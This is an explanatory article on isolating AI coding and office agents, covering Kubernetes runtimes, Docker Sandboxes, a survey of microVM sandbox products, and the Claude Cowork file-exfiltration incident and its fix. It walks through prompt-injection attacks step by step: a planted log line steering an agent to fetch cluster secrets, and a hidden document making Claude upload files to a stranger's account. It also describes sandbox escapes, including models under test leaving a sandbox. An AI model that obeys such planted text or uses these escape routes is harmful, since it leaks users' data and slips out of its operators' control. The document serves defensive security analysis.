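Companies that run many containers usually manage them with Kubernetes, which spreads them over a group of machines called a cluster and starts them in small groups called pods. By default a pod uses the machine's ordinary engine, normally runc, but an operator can install others and name each one with a setting called a RuntimeClass. A pod's description can then specify an engine by name.

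*Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Narasimha, 2026) describes gVisor and Kata Containers as established choices for code that an agent writes. gVisor slows down programs that make many system calls. Kata Containers runs each pod in a small virtual machine with its own kernel. An operator can keep a company's database in an ordinary container and run the agent's scripts under gVisor in the same cluster.

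Agent Sandbox, a Kubernetes project, adds a type of object that represents a single isolated environment, which keeps its identity and data while an agent works. The project can also keep a pool of environments ready, so that each session gets a fresh one without a long wait. The operator still has to name the engine in the object's ordinary pod description. An operator who forgets to do so may get a normal container.

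None of this changes what the agent can do to the cluster. Every pod runs under a service account, an identity for programs. Kubernetes puts a token for that account in a file inside the pod unless the operator turns this off. Anyone who holds the token can send requests to the API server, the program that people and software use to manage the cluster. The API server checks the account against a list of permitted actions, such as reading logs, fetching stored passwords or starting new pods.

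The engine determines which kernel handles a program's system calls, but it doesn't affect which stored passwords the program can fetch. To fetch one, a program only has to open a network connection and send the API server a request with its token. gVisor and Kata both allow this because ordinary software does it all the time. The API server then grants or refuses the request based on the program's service account.

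Suppose an operations team uses an agent to investigate crashes, running it under gVisor with an account that can read the logs and all the stored passwords in the cluster. An attacker who controls one small program there writes an instruction into that program's log. The agent reads the log, follows the instruction and requests the passwords, and the API server supplies them. This attack succeeds even when gVisor works perfectly.

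An account that is allowed to create pods is even riskier, because the agent can use it to get around its own engine. It could request a new pod that uses runc, runs in privileged mode and mounts the host's folders. Access to the Docker socket creates the same problem, except that the request goes to the Docker service instead of the API server. An operator can apply Kubernetes' "restricted" security standard to a namespace, a named division of the cluster, to block pods that ask for privileged mode, the host's network or the host's folders.

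Narasimha recommends separate controls for the account. The pod that runs generated code should have no token, since a script that analyses a file has no reason to contact the API server. The agent's account should have read-only permissions in a few namespaces, and should not be able to read passwords or tokens or run commands inside other pods. For cloud services, short-lived credentials tied to the account should replace permanent keys, but these also come with the account, whichever sandbox engine is used.

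When an agent acts for a particular person, Narasimha wants the API server to check that person's permissions as well. A junior employee then couldn't use a powerful agent to do something they aren't allowed to do directly. This partly addresses Hardy's confused deputy problem, because each request would identify the person the agent is acting for. It doesn't help when that person has broad permissions and the instruction comes from a planted log entry.

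A list of permitted actions is also coarse. It can let an agent change how many copies of a program run, but it can't stop the agent from setting the number to zero, which would shut the program down. Kubernetes can check the contents of each request with an admission policy, and Narasimha gives an example that rejects any agent account's request to do this. In the proposed design, agents have no direct network route to the API server and must go through tool servers that hold the credentials. The admission policy still applies if an agent steals a token and reaches the API server another way. The paper reports no measurements, so it's unclear how much these controls would slow ordinary work or how many attacks they would stop.

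## Docker Sandboxes: a virtual machine for each agent session

On a developer's own computer, the sandbox product determines the engine, whereas a cluster lets operators choose one for each pod. Docker Sandboxes, Docker's product for coding agents, runs each agent, such as Claude Code or Codex, in a microVM with its own kernel rather than relying on a container.

### Why a container was not enough

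Coding agents often need a Docker service to build images or start the database that a project's tests use. An ordinary container doesn't have one, and the usual ways to add it weaken the container's isolation. Mounting the host's Docker socket gives the agent control of the host, as it did in PentAGI and DarkMoon. Running a second Docker service inside the container requires privileged mode. Docker's *Architecture* recommends mounting the socket only for trusted tools, and running the second service for automated build pipelines.

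A container can sometimes reach the host's Docker service even when the socket isn't mounted. In August 2025, Docker fixed a flaw in Docker Desktop that let a malicious container send commands to the service, which could expose the user's files. Enhanced Container Isolation, Docker's stricter option, did not prevent this.

Docker's *Why MicroVMs* rules out WebAssembly because an agent can't install system packages or run arbitrary shell commands there. Full virtual machines would work, but Docker considers them slow and hard to reuse across projects.

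Docker Sandboxes runs a private Docker service inside the virtual machine, so the agent can use all of Docker's features. A build service with a few fixed functions, like the one in AppSci-Bench, wouldn't meet a coding agent's needs.

### Inside the virtual machine

According to Docker's *Isolation layers*, the agent runs under an ordinary account but can use root's powers at any time. The design therefore doesn't try to protect anything inside the virtual machine from the agent. *The Untrusted Autonomous Workload* (2026), a post on Docker's blog, describes how its author first felt this had to be wrong. The author came to agree with it because an agent has to install packages and build images, and the aim is to keep the consequences off the laptop.

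Docker therefore has to enforce every limit from outside the virtual machine. *CVE-2026-18171* (2026), published by Spain's cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, describes a flaw that let code in a sandbox write to a host folder the developer had attached as read-only, because Docker had applied the read-only limit only inside the virtual machine.

The private Docker service can't see the host's containers or those of other sandboxes. An attacker who takes it over gains root in the virtual machine, where the agent already had root. The main drawback is disk use, since each sandbox downloads its own images instead of sharing them. In the blog post's test, building the same website took 1 minute 45 seconds on the host and 1 minute 29 seconds in a sandbox. One run of each can't show that sandboxes are faster, but it suggests that the virtual machine doesn't slow down a long build much.

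A sandbox can't connect directly to the host's network or to another sandbox. All its ordinary (TCP) connections go through a proxy on the host, and Docker's *Default security posture* explains that the proxy blocks any destination that no rule allows. Developers start from one of several sets of rules. The University of Cambridge's *Docker sandboxes for agentic AI* recommends starting with the "Balanced" set, which allows common development services, and widening it project by project.

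The default rules still allow fairly broad access. One entry covers every address under googleapis.com, which hosts many Google services besides AI models, and Docker advises developers to remove the entries they don't need. According to MITRE's *CVE-2026-12039* (2026), the rules didn't cover the look-ups that turn a site's name into a network address until version 0.33.0, so data could leave through them. Look-ups now follow the same rules as other traffic.

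### One request to GitHub

Suppose an agent has fixed a bug and uses gh, GitHub's command-line program, to open a pull request (a proposed change for others to review). The developer has logged in to GitHub on the host and, following Docker's *Authenticate command-line tools*, has set up Docker to get the access token from the host's copy of gh when needed.

1. Inside the virtual machine, gh finds a placeholder, such as "proxy-managed", where it expects the token, and puts the placeholder in its request.
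2. The request leaves the virtual machine and arrives at the proxy on the host.
3. The proxy checks that a rule allows connections to GitHub.
4. Docker's program on the host gets the token from gh, or reuses a copy it fetched within the past 55 minutes.
5. The proxy replaces the placeholder with the token and sends the request to GitHub.
6. GitHub's reply returns through the proxy to the agent. The token stays on the host.

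The proxy has to decrypt an encrypted request before changing it. Programs in the sandbox accept certificates that the proxy issues, so they treat the proxy as though it were GitHub. The proxy encrypts the request again before sending it on. If a program uses an unencrypted connection, the proxy doesn't add the token.

A developer can also give Docker a key directly, such as an API key for a model provider. Docker's *Manage credentials* explains that Docker keeps the key in the operating system's credential store, which is the Keychain on macOS, the Credential Manager on Windows and usually the desktop keyring on Linux. On a Linux server without a keyring, Docker saves the key in a file protected only by file permissions. An agent in a sandbox can't read that file, but an agent that the developer runs directly on the server can.

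With this design, a planted instruction can't make the agent send the token to an attacker, who might otherwise use it for months. But while the sandbox is running, the agent can make any request to GitHub that the token permits. The proxy is a deputy in Hardy's sense because it adds the developer's authority to each request to the right address, regardless of who prompted it.

Rules that check only the address can't stop an agent from publishing a project's .env file as a public snippet on GitHub, the blog post's example. The snippet service is also among the GitHub addresses that receive the token, so the proxy could authenticate the upload. Docker (2026) has since described rules that also check the path within a site, which would help a team that makes the effort to write them.

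A more reliable remedy is a token with fewer permissions, ideally limited to one repository. By default, a stored key for a service such as GitHub or OpenAI works in all sandboxes, but developers can also restrict it to one.

A service can also reveal a key by repeating it in an error message. When developers set up a key for a service Docker doesn't already support, the proxy searches replies for the key and masks it. Docker warns that this can't catch every form the key might take.

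### Direct mode and clone mode

An agent needs to exchange some data with the host to be useful to a developer, and much of the remaining risk comes from those exchanges. stack.watch's *Docker Sandboxes Docker Sandboxes* (2026) lists 12 flaws published this year, several of which involve passing files or credentials between the sandbox and the host.

The workspace is the largest opening, and Docker offers three settings for it.

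| Workspace | Project files the agent can read on the host | Project files it can change there | How its work gets back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct mode | All | All | Immediately |
| Clone mode | All | None | The developer fetches it through Git |
| No workspace | None | None | The developer copies files out |

An agent started in a project folder with no other options runs in direct mode. It can change everything in the folder, including Git hooks, editor settings and build scripts that the developer's tools may later run on the host. Claude Code's much lighter sandbox blocks writes to several of these files, so on this point it protects the developer better than a virtual machine in direct mode.

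Docker advises treating the changed files like a pull request from an untrusted contributor and reviewing them before running anything. This takes discipline because Git hooks don't appear in the usual list of changes. The blogger had let Claude Code rewrite hundreds of files on a personal website and had never opened the folder where hooks are kept.

Docker also warns about hard links, which give one file more than one name. If a file in the project has another name elsewhere on the disk, any change the agent makes to it appears there too.

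In clone mode, the sandbox can read the developer's repository but not write to it. The agent works on a private copy inside the virtual machine and saves its changes there as commits. The developer fetches the commits and decides which to merge. A planted hook stays in the virtual machine, because Git doesn't include hooks in commits. The commits could still contain a malicious build script, but the developer can see that change and read it before merging.

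Until version 0.54.0, released in November 2026, fetching went through a local network port that required no password, so other accounts on the same computer could read the repository and its history. Fetching now goes through a connection restricted to the developer's account.

In clone mode, the agent can still read every file in the repository's folder, including .env files that Git ignores, so Docker recommends storing secrets somewhere else. Docker also says that credentials in the repository's Git settings stay on the host. But that settings file is in the folder the sandbox can read, so Docker probably means only that the agent's copy of the repository doesn't use those settings.

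### Skills, SSH keys and MCP servers

Docker says an agent's personal settings and hooks stay on the host, but Docker shares a host folder of skills with the sandboxes of supported agents. When Docker (2026) introduced the folder in July, new sandboxes could write to it by default.

Because agents follow the instructions in a skill, a sandbox with write access to the folder can influence others. Docker's *Share agent skills* warns that this includes sandboxes that can only read the folder. An agent working on a stranger's project could be tricked into changing a skill that another agent later loads while working on a client's code. The changed skill wouldn't run on the host by itself. Docker made read-only access the default in version 0.43.0, but sandboxes created earlier keep their existing access until the developer recreates them. Developers can also leave the folder out when they create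 a sandbox.

Another opening is the SSH agent, a small program on the host that holds a developer's private keys and signs things with them on request. Docker gives sandboxes a connection to this program by default, although AI agent packages in Docker's newest format have to request it. Code in the sandbox can't read or copy the keys, but it can request signatures and use them to log in to any server that accepts the keys, if the network rules allow the connection. It can also sign commits in the developer's name, which requires no network connection.

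According to Docker's list of defaults, a new sandbox has no credentials unless the developer provides them. SSH keys do stay out of the sandbox, but SSH forwarding lets the sandbox obtain signatures, which are enough to log in. Forwarding is safer than copying a key mainly because the access ends when the sandbox stops, whereas a thief could keep using a copied key. Developers who don't use SSH for their code can turn forwarding off without losing anything.

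In July 2026, Docker added another SSH feature, which let developers log in to a sandbox from the host. These sessions undermined the credential proxy by passing API keys and GitHub tokens from the developer's environment variables into the sandbox, where the agent could read the real values. Docker stopped this by default five days later.

Local MCP servers give the agent the most power outside the virtual machine, because they run on the host with the developer's permissions. Anthropic's Claude Cowork also runs them on the host. If a server has a tool for reading files, the agent can use it to read files outside the workspace, and if a server starts a container, it uses the host's Docker service. The agent gets this access only after the developer registers a server, and Docker tells developers to treat each one as trusted software. But even a trustworthy server carries out the agent's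 requests, and the agent may have been manipulated by text it read from untrusted sources.

### Five microVM sandboxes on a Mac

All these settings take time to understand, and many developers don't use a sandbox at all. *SideKernel* (Prasakis, October 2026) presents a survey on why they don't, and a microVM sandbox for macOS designed to be easier to use.

Of the 68 people in the survey who used coding agents, 26 were using a sandbox, seven had stopped and 35 had never used one. A third of the 68 worked in security, so Prasakis expects sandbox use to be lower among developers in general. Those who had used a sandbox complained most often about having to set everything up again, network connections and sharing files with the host. Six of the seven who had stopped said the security wasn't worth the effort.

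The survey only partly supports the idea that difficulty keeps people from using sandboxes. Of the 35 respondents who had never used one, 21 had never considered it, and only four had looked into one and found it too difficult. A sandbox that is on by default, like the one in Codex, would probably protect more of them than one that is easier to set up.

Prasakis then listed 22 products, including SideKernel, and kept those that use microVMs, run locally on a Mac and offer an interactive command line. Six qualified, but VibeBox would not run. Prasakis ran 23 tests on the other five, based on the survey's main complaints. A product passed a test if it had a documented built-in way to do the task, however awkward.

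| Product | File sharing (9 tests) | Networking (5) | Set-up (9) | Total (23) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Docker Sandboxes | 6 | 5 | 8 | 19 |
| SideKernel | 8 | 3 | 8 | 19 |
| Microsandbox | 5 | 3 | 4 | 12 |
| Shuru | 5 | 3 | 4 | 12 |
| SmolVM | 5 | 3 | 4 | 12 |

The file tests included changing a shared file from both the Mac and the sandbox, opening a 10-gigabyte file and pasting an image into Claude Code. In the networking tests, Prasakis tried to reach a web server in the sandbox from the Mac, and to block all outgoing traffic except to one site. SideKernel failed the blocking test because its single switch blocks everything except Claude's service and can't allow a chosen site. Docker Sandboxes was the only product that could list the sites a sandbox had contacted.

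In the set-up tests, all five products kept installed packages and settings after a restart. Microsandbox, Shuru and SmolVM lost points because they came without a coding agent installed, had no store for secrets and couldn't save a running sandbox's disk. Microsandbox and SmolVM are mainly for programs that start sandboxes automatically, so a test of interactive use doesn't suit them well.

The totals are approximate. Prasakis built one of the products and did all the testing, and every test counts the same. The scoring of one file test also seems looser than its written definition, which requires the developer to bring an outside file into the sandbox without typing a command on the host. Docker Sandboxes, Microsandbox and SmolVM passed by using such a command, so each would lose a point under the written definition. Docker Sandboxes failed both clipboard tests, but it might pass them now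 because its current documentation describes optional settings for copying text out and pasting images in.

### Counting a shared login as a feature

Docker Sandboxes failed only one set-up test, credential inheritance. This test checks whether a developer who has logged in to Claude on the Mac can use it in a new sandbox without logging in again. Only SideKernel passed, but it failed a different test because it has no store for secrets other than Claude's.

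Counting this as a success is odd for a sandbox, because isolation is supposed to prevent programs from inheriting the developer's accounts without asking. A product that copied the developer's login file into the virtual machine would pass, even though any malicious package there could steal it, while a product that gives the agent nothing until the developer provides it, as Saltzer and Schroeder recommended, would fail.

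SideKernel's own method is better than the test requires. Like Docker's, its proxy adds the credential on the host, and macOS asks for the developer's password before SideKernel can read it. The credential is inside the sandbox only if the developer first logs in there, in which case SideKernel moves it to the Keychain and deletes the copy. The sandbox still inherits the use of the account. In practice the difference from Docker Sandboxes is small, since a developer who stores a key with Docker once can use it in every later sandbox.

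The study also tests whether a product can store Claude's credentials, but not whether code in the sandbox can read them. If it tested both, a product would need a login that is convenient and protected to get full marks.

Several other conveniences in SideKernel weaken the boundary a little. SideKernel automatically makes any network service that starts in the sandbox available on the Mac, and Prasakis acknowledges that a malicious agent could use this to expose a harmful service. The clipboard works in both directions, so code in the sandbox can control what the developer pastes next. Docker made copying text out of a sandbox optional in November 2026, and advises checking the clipboard after running untrusted code.

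SideKernel also lets users save a sandbox's installed software and settings for all later sandboxes. This addresses the complaint in the survey about starting from scratch, but it carries any changes a malicious package has already made into every new sandbox.

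## Claude Cowork: files that left through a permitted address

Docker Sandboxes and SideKernel are for developers, who can at least read the commands an agent runs. Claude Cowork is Anthropic's agent for office work. The user connects a folder on their computer and describes a task, such as making an expense report from scanned receipts, and Claude works through the steps. Anthropic released it for Macs on 12 January 2026 as a research preview. Willison tried it at launch and considered it Claude Code in a less intimidating interface, with a file sandbox already set up for people who may not know what a sandbox is.

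That sandbox was a full virtual machine, a much stronger boundary than the one around Claude Code's commands. Two days later, researchers showed that a stranger could still obtain a user's confidential files without breaking out of the virtual machine.

### People who can't judge a command

Claude Code's approval prompts are designed for users who understand shell commands. Anthropic gives an example of a one-line command that a Cowork user might have been asked to approve, which deletes every .tmp file in a folder and its subfolders. To judge this command, the user has to know how it selects files, where it starts looking and whether anything there matters. An accountant who can't read it can only approve it blindly, which gives no protection, or refuse it, which stops the work.

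Anthropic therefore wanted a boundary that was "absolute and always-on", with no exceptions for the user to grant. The user still has to choose which folder to connect. Most people can make that choice, but it has large consequences because the agent can then access everything in the folder.

### The first design

The virtual machine ran under Apple's virtualisation software on a Mac and Microsoft's on Windows. Cowork mounted two host folders, the one the user had chosen and the .claude folder. The user's credentials stayed in the host's keychain. For each session, the virtual machine received a limited token that could be revoked without affecting the user's own login.

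The agent loop, the part of the runtime that sends text to the model and carries out its tool calls, also ran inside the virtual machine, so Cowork, unlike Claude Code, had no program outside the sandbox that could exempt a command from it.

Two of the six main isolation mechanisms would have kept working if an attacker had gained root inside the virtual machine, because the host enforced them. Anthropic deliberately kept the other four minimal. Pluto Security likewise concluded, in an outside analysis, that Anthropic treats the edge of the virtual machine as the security perimeter and doesn't rely on layers of protection inside it. Anthropic accepted that a compromised Claude could damage anything in the connected folder, but aimed to make that folder the only thing Claude could reach until the user added connectors, which link Claude to services such as email.

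### A chain of permissions

PromptArmor, a company that monitors the AI products its customers use, published *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* on 14 January, two days after the launch. Willison (2026) summarised the report the same day under the same title.

In PromptArmor's demonstration, a user connected a folder of confidential property documents, added a document that contained hidden instructions, and asked Claude to use that document to analyse the folder. Claude uploaded a loan estimate to an attacker's Anthropic account without anyone having to approve any step. The file contained financial figures and parts of Social Security numbers, and the attacker could then ask Claude questions about it.

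| What happened | What permitted it |
|---|---|
| Claude read the loan documents | The user had connected the folder |
| Claude read the planted instructions | The user had added the document and asked Claude to use it |
| Claude ran a command that uploaded a file | Commands inside the virtual machine needed no approval |
| The request left the virtual machine | The egress allowlist included the address of Anthropic's API, the service through which programs use Claude |
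| Anthropic stored the file in the stranger's account | The request carried a valid key for that account, which the planted document had supplied |

Each of these permissions is reasonable by itself. Claude has to read documents to analyse them, and Cowork has to contact Anthropic's API to work. The network proxy checked only whether the destination was on its list of permitted addresses, and it was. Anthropic's servers received a valid key and put the file in the account the key belonged to, as they would for any customer. No control checked whether that account belonged to the person whose files were being uploaded.

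The keychain didn't help either, because it protects the user's keys from theft and this attack used an outsider's key that came in with the document. Credential proxies like Docker's also guard against key theft, so they would not by themselves have caught the outsider's key.

PromptArmor used Claude Haiku, a small model, for this demonstration. Claude Opus 4.5, which resists planted instructions better, leaked customer records in a separate test that exploited the same weakness.

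Anthropic credits an outside disclosure for its account of the incident but does not name the researchers. Its description closely matches PromptArmor's, except that Anthropic says the malicious file was in the connected folder, while in PromptArmor's account the user uploaded it.

### A warning eleven weeks earlier

The weakness predated Cowork. In October 2025, the security researcher Johann Rehberger showed in Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate* that planted instructions could make the code tool in Claude's chat product send a user's data to someone else's Anthropic account. In his demonstration, the tool sent the user's most recent conversation. Its default network setting was called "Package managers only" but also allowed connections to Anthropic's API, so the name could mislead even a careful user.

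Rehberger reported the problem on 25 October. Anthropic closed the report within an hour as out of scope, saying it concerned model safety. Five days later, the company said the report should have been in scope. Cowork still launched with the same problem about eleven weeks after the report.

The first classification probably mattered because the remedy depends on where the fault lies. If the fault is in the model, the remedy is to train it to refuse such instructions, and Claude did refuse many of Rehberger's attempts before one worked reliably. But a network rule that let a stranger's key through would still have been a fault, no matter how well the model behaved.

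At launch, Anthropic also asked users to watch for "suspicious actions that may indicate prompt injection". Willison objected that this was unfair to people who don't program, and PromptArmor agreed. The advice brought back the supervision the virtual machine was supposed to make unnecessary. PromptArmor also pointed out that Anthropic told users to keep sensitive files away from Cowork while encouraging them to use it to organise their desktops, where many people keep such files.

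### Tying requests to the session

Apostol (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Vulnerability Exposes Cowork AI to Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection*, reported on 16 January that Anthropic planned to change the virtual machine and how it used the API. Anthropic eventually fixed the vulnerability by adding a second proxy, inside the virtual machine, that intercepts traffic to Anthropic's API. The proxy passes only requests that carry the token Anthropic issued to that session, and rejects any other key.

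A planted instruction could still lead Claude to upload a file, but the session's token ties the upload to the user's own access, and a stranger's key no longer gets through. The proxy also blocks request headers that would make Anthropic's servers fetch something from another address, presumably because such requests could carry data out too.

The check had to happen on the user's side because, on Anthropic's servers, a request from Cowork looks the same as one from any other program that uses the API. A file sent with the stranger's key looks like the stranger's own upload. Only the virtual machine has the information needed to link the request to a particular user's session. Rehberger had suggested the same kind of limit in October, proposing that the sandbox let Claude communicate only with the logged-in user's account.

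An agent with root privileges could interfere with a proxy inside the virtual machine. Docker enforces its limits from outside for this reason. Cowork's agent ran as an ordinary user, so the new check depends on the agent not gaining root. According to Pluto Security, Cowork also filters outgoing traffic on the host. That filter would still restrict destinations if the inner proxy failed, but filtering by destination did not stop the files from leaving before.

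### An address is a set of functions

Anthropic now describes each allowlist entry as a "capability grant", meaning that an allowed address makes available every function that anyone can reach there. It had previously thought of the allowlist as a filter on destinations. Allowing Anthropic's API so that Claude could run also allowed file uploads to any Anthropic account.

The session token brings Cowork's access closer to Hardy's capabilities, because it ties a request to one user's session as well as to an address. Hardy's capabilities were still much narrower, since each covered a single file.

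Anthropic could make this fix because it runs the service at the other end and issues the tokens. Most addresses on an allowlist belong to someone else. Pluto Security lists GitHub and the package registries PyPI and npm among the few addresses that Cowork's network rules allowed on business plans. People can publish to all three as well as download from them. A proxy could apply the same idea to GitHub by passing only requests that carry the user's own token, but someone would have to write and maintain a rule for each service. Rehberger suspected that other addresses on the default list permitted similar leaks.

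A company reviewing its allowlist should therefore check whether a stranger could use their own account at each address to receive files. If so, the company can remove the address, allow only downloads from it, or knowingly accept the risk. According to Anthropic's *Claude Cowork architecture overview*, organisations on the Enterprise plan start with no network access.

A flaw in an allowed service can also let an agent out of its sandbox. OpenAI (2026) disclosed in July that models under test had left a sandbox through a flaw in the only service they were allowed to use.

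Anthropic also concludes that components a company builds itself are usually weaker than established ones, since the virtualisation software held and Anthropic's own allowlist proxy failed. The advice is good in general but doesn't quite fit this case. A proxy with decades of testing would have passed the same request if given the same list, because the mistake was the decision to check only the address.

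### Moving the agent loop to the host

When everything ran in the virtual machine, any start-up failure made Cowork unusable, and Claude couldn't tell the user what was wrong. Anthropic moved the agent loop to the host, but the commands and code that Claude writes still run in the virtual machine. If the virtual machine fails now, commands return an error until it recovers, but Claude can still talk to the user and use its file and web tools.

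Local MCP servers moved to the host as well. They were harder to audit inside the virtual machine, and updates to the machine could break the software they depended on. Some couldn't work there because they had to communicate with other programs on the host, such as a database. Anthropic now treats them like any other software a user chooses to install, and administrators can switch them off on computers their company manages.

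Later in the year, Anthropic also began running sessions on its own servers, which is now the default.

| | First version | Later local sessions | Cloud sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent loop | Virtual machine | User's computer | Anthropic's servers |
| Commands and code that Claude writes | Virtual machine | Virtual machine | Anthropic's servers |
| Access to the user's folders | Mounted in the virtual machine | Mounted, and also through tools on the host | Through the desktop app |
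| Local MCP servers | Virtual machine | User's computer | User's computer, through the desktop app |

Anthropic says that moving the loop had minimal security impact, because the virtual machine still enforces file and network limits on the code the agent runs. The claim is convincing for that code. Although the program that calls the model is on the host, the model can only request the tools that program offers, and shell commands still go to the virtual machine. The January attack would have worked in either arrangement, and the fix would have stopped it in both.

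The claim is weaker for everything else the agent does. According to Anthropic's *Claude Cowork desktop architecture overview*, file reads and writes, web fetches and local MCP servers all run on the host, behind a permission system in the application. In the first version, the tools could reach only what the host had mounted, but in the later one, a program with all the user's access has to check each path and refuse any that aren't allowed. A mistake in that check could expose any file the user can open. OpenClaw's folder check had this kind of flaw.

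The move also brought back exceptions to the folder boundary. Anthropic's product for US government agencies uses the later arrangement, and Anthropic's *Security and data handling* explains that the product's file tools stay within the connected folders by default but can ask the user for permission to go outside them. Such a request is easier to judge than a shell command, since most people can tell whether Claude needs a file such as their tax return. Administrators can restore a firm limit with a list of permitted folders, which the application enforces without asking the user.

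Network rules have similar gaps. In the government product, the allowlist covers commands, package installations and web fetches, but not web searches or connectors. In the ordinary product, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork safely*, it doesn't cover web fetches either. Those fetches run on Anthropic's servers and can open only search results and addresses the user has shared. A person who sets the network rule to "none" may not expect that Claude can still send mail through a connector.

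The older arrangement was less secure than it appeared, which lends some support to Anthropic's claim. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Claude Cowork could escape its local VM and read credentials*, researchers at Accomplish AI showed in July 2026 that a local session could read and change files across a Mac, far outside the connected folder. This was possible because the host shared many more files with the virtual machine than the session needed and relied on limits inside the machine to hide the rest. Docker's read-only limit had the same weakness. Accomplish AI estimated that about 500,000 Mac users had been exposed. Anthropic closed the report as "informative" without a direct fix. Running sessions in the cloud, which later became the default, avoids the problem, but people who kept running Cowork locally remained exposed unless they tightened its settings.

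### Read-only, read-write and no-delete folders

Anthropic lets users connect a folder as read-only, read-write, or read-write without deletion. Someone preparing an expense report could connect the receipts as read-only and give Claude write access to an empty folder for the report, so that Claude couldn't change or delete the receipts if it misunderstood the task.

The no-delete mode suits jobs such as sorting a shared folder, where Claude needs to create and change files but not delete them. It doesn't protect a file's contents, because an agent that can write to the file can overwrite them. Claude also asks before permanently deleting anything, in every approval mode.

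None of the three modes would have prevented the loss in January, because it required only that Claude could read the loan estimate. To keep a file from leaving, the user has to keep it out of the folder. In the government product, a user can attach single files to a conversation instead of connecting a folder, which gives the virtual machine read-only access to only those files.

In every mode, the application has to follow symbolic links before it checks a path, as OpenClaw now does. Companies can also restrict which folders employees may connect. Anthropic's *Desktop and filesystem access* describes three settings for a version of the app that uses other companies' model services. If there is no list of allowed folders, employees can connect any folder they can open themselves. A list limits them to folders inside the listed ones, and an empty list blocks all folders. In that version,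 the agent has full read and write access to any connected folder, so administrators can't rely on the modes that limit access.

### What security software can't inspect

Many companies install endpoint detection and response software on employees' computers. It records which programs start and what they do, and raises an alarm when the pattern resembles an attack. It can observe commands that Claude Code runs on the host, but Cowork's virtual machine appears to it as a single opaque process. The isolation that protects the host from Claude also prevents the software from monitoring what Claude does inside the virtual machine.

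Moving the loop to the host may have made some of this visible again, because the application now opens files itself. The code Claude writes, which a security team would most want to watch, remains hidden. Cloud sessions run entirely outside the company's computers, so the software can't inspect them.

Anthropic instead lets administrators export logs of Cowork's activity in a standard format called OpenTelemetry. Until at least the middle of 2026, these logs were the only central record, since Cowork's activity didn't appear in audit logs or in the Compliance API, the service that gives companies records of their employees' use of Claude. The Compliance API now covers it.

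Logs arrive after the event, and Anthropic acknowledges that they are not equivalent to live monitoring. They are least useful for the kind of theft that happened in Cowork because, according to Anthropic, once a planted instruction has steered the agent, the log shows only a successful, authorised request. An investigator reading the January log would have found Cowork contacting Anthropic, as it routinely does. The government product's exported records contain the tool's name, the outcome, the duration and whether the user approved the action, but these wouldn't identify whose account received a file. An agency can also route all traffic through its own proxy and inspect it there, but it has to know what to look for.

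### Sessions on Anthropic's servers

Cowork now runs most sessions on Anthropic's servers, in a sandbox that it destroys when the session ends. On the Pro and Max plans, the only tasks that still run on users' own computers are those started there before 6 October 2026. According to Anthropic's *What to expect with Claude Cowork in the cloud*, the newest version, which merges Cowork with ordinary chat, has no option to run tasks locally.

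Running the sandbox on Anthropic's infrastructure removes several weaknesses of the local design. Outgoing traffic passes through a proxy outside the sandbox, and code inside the sandbox can't reconfigure that proxy. The only tokens in the sandbox expire within hours, and connector tokens never enter it. A break-out would reach Anthropic's infrastructure instead of the user's laptop, which is better for the user but makes the service a more attractive target.

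The drawback is that work on local files no longer stays on the computer. Claude reaches connected folders through the desktop app, and Anthropic's servers process whatever it opens. Local sessions already sent the text Claude read to Anthropic's model, so for many users this is a difference of degree. For a company with rules about where its documents may be, it can determine whether the company can use this setup.

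Anthropic warns that isolation limits where Claude's code runs but "doesn't limit what Claude reads or does". A cloud session can still read an email from a stranger and then act through the user's accounts. Approval prompts have returned for such actions. Anthropic's *Get started with Claude Cowork* describes a manual mode that asks the user for approval, an automatic mode that reviews most actions and blocks those it flags as unsafe, and a mode that skips approvals. In the merged version of chat and Cowork, automatic mode is becoming the default on all paid plans except Enterprise.

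Users can also require Claude to ask before each use of a particular connector tool, such as the one that sends email. This is a sensible use of a prompt because someone who can't read a shell command can still judge whether a message should go to the address on the screen. But the rule applies only to the chosen tool, and Claude may be able to get the same information through another one without asking.
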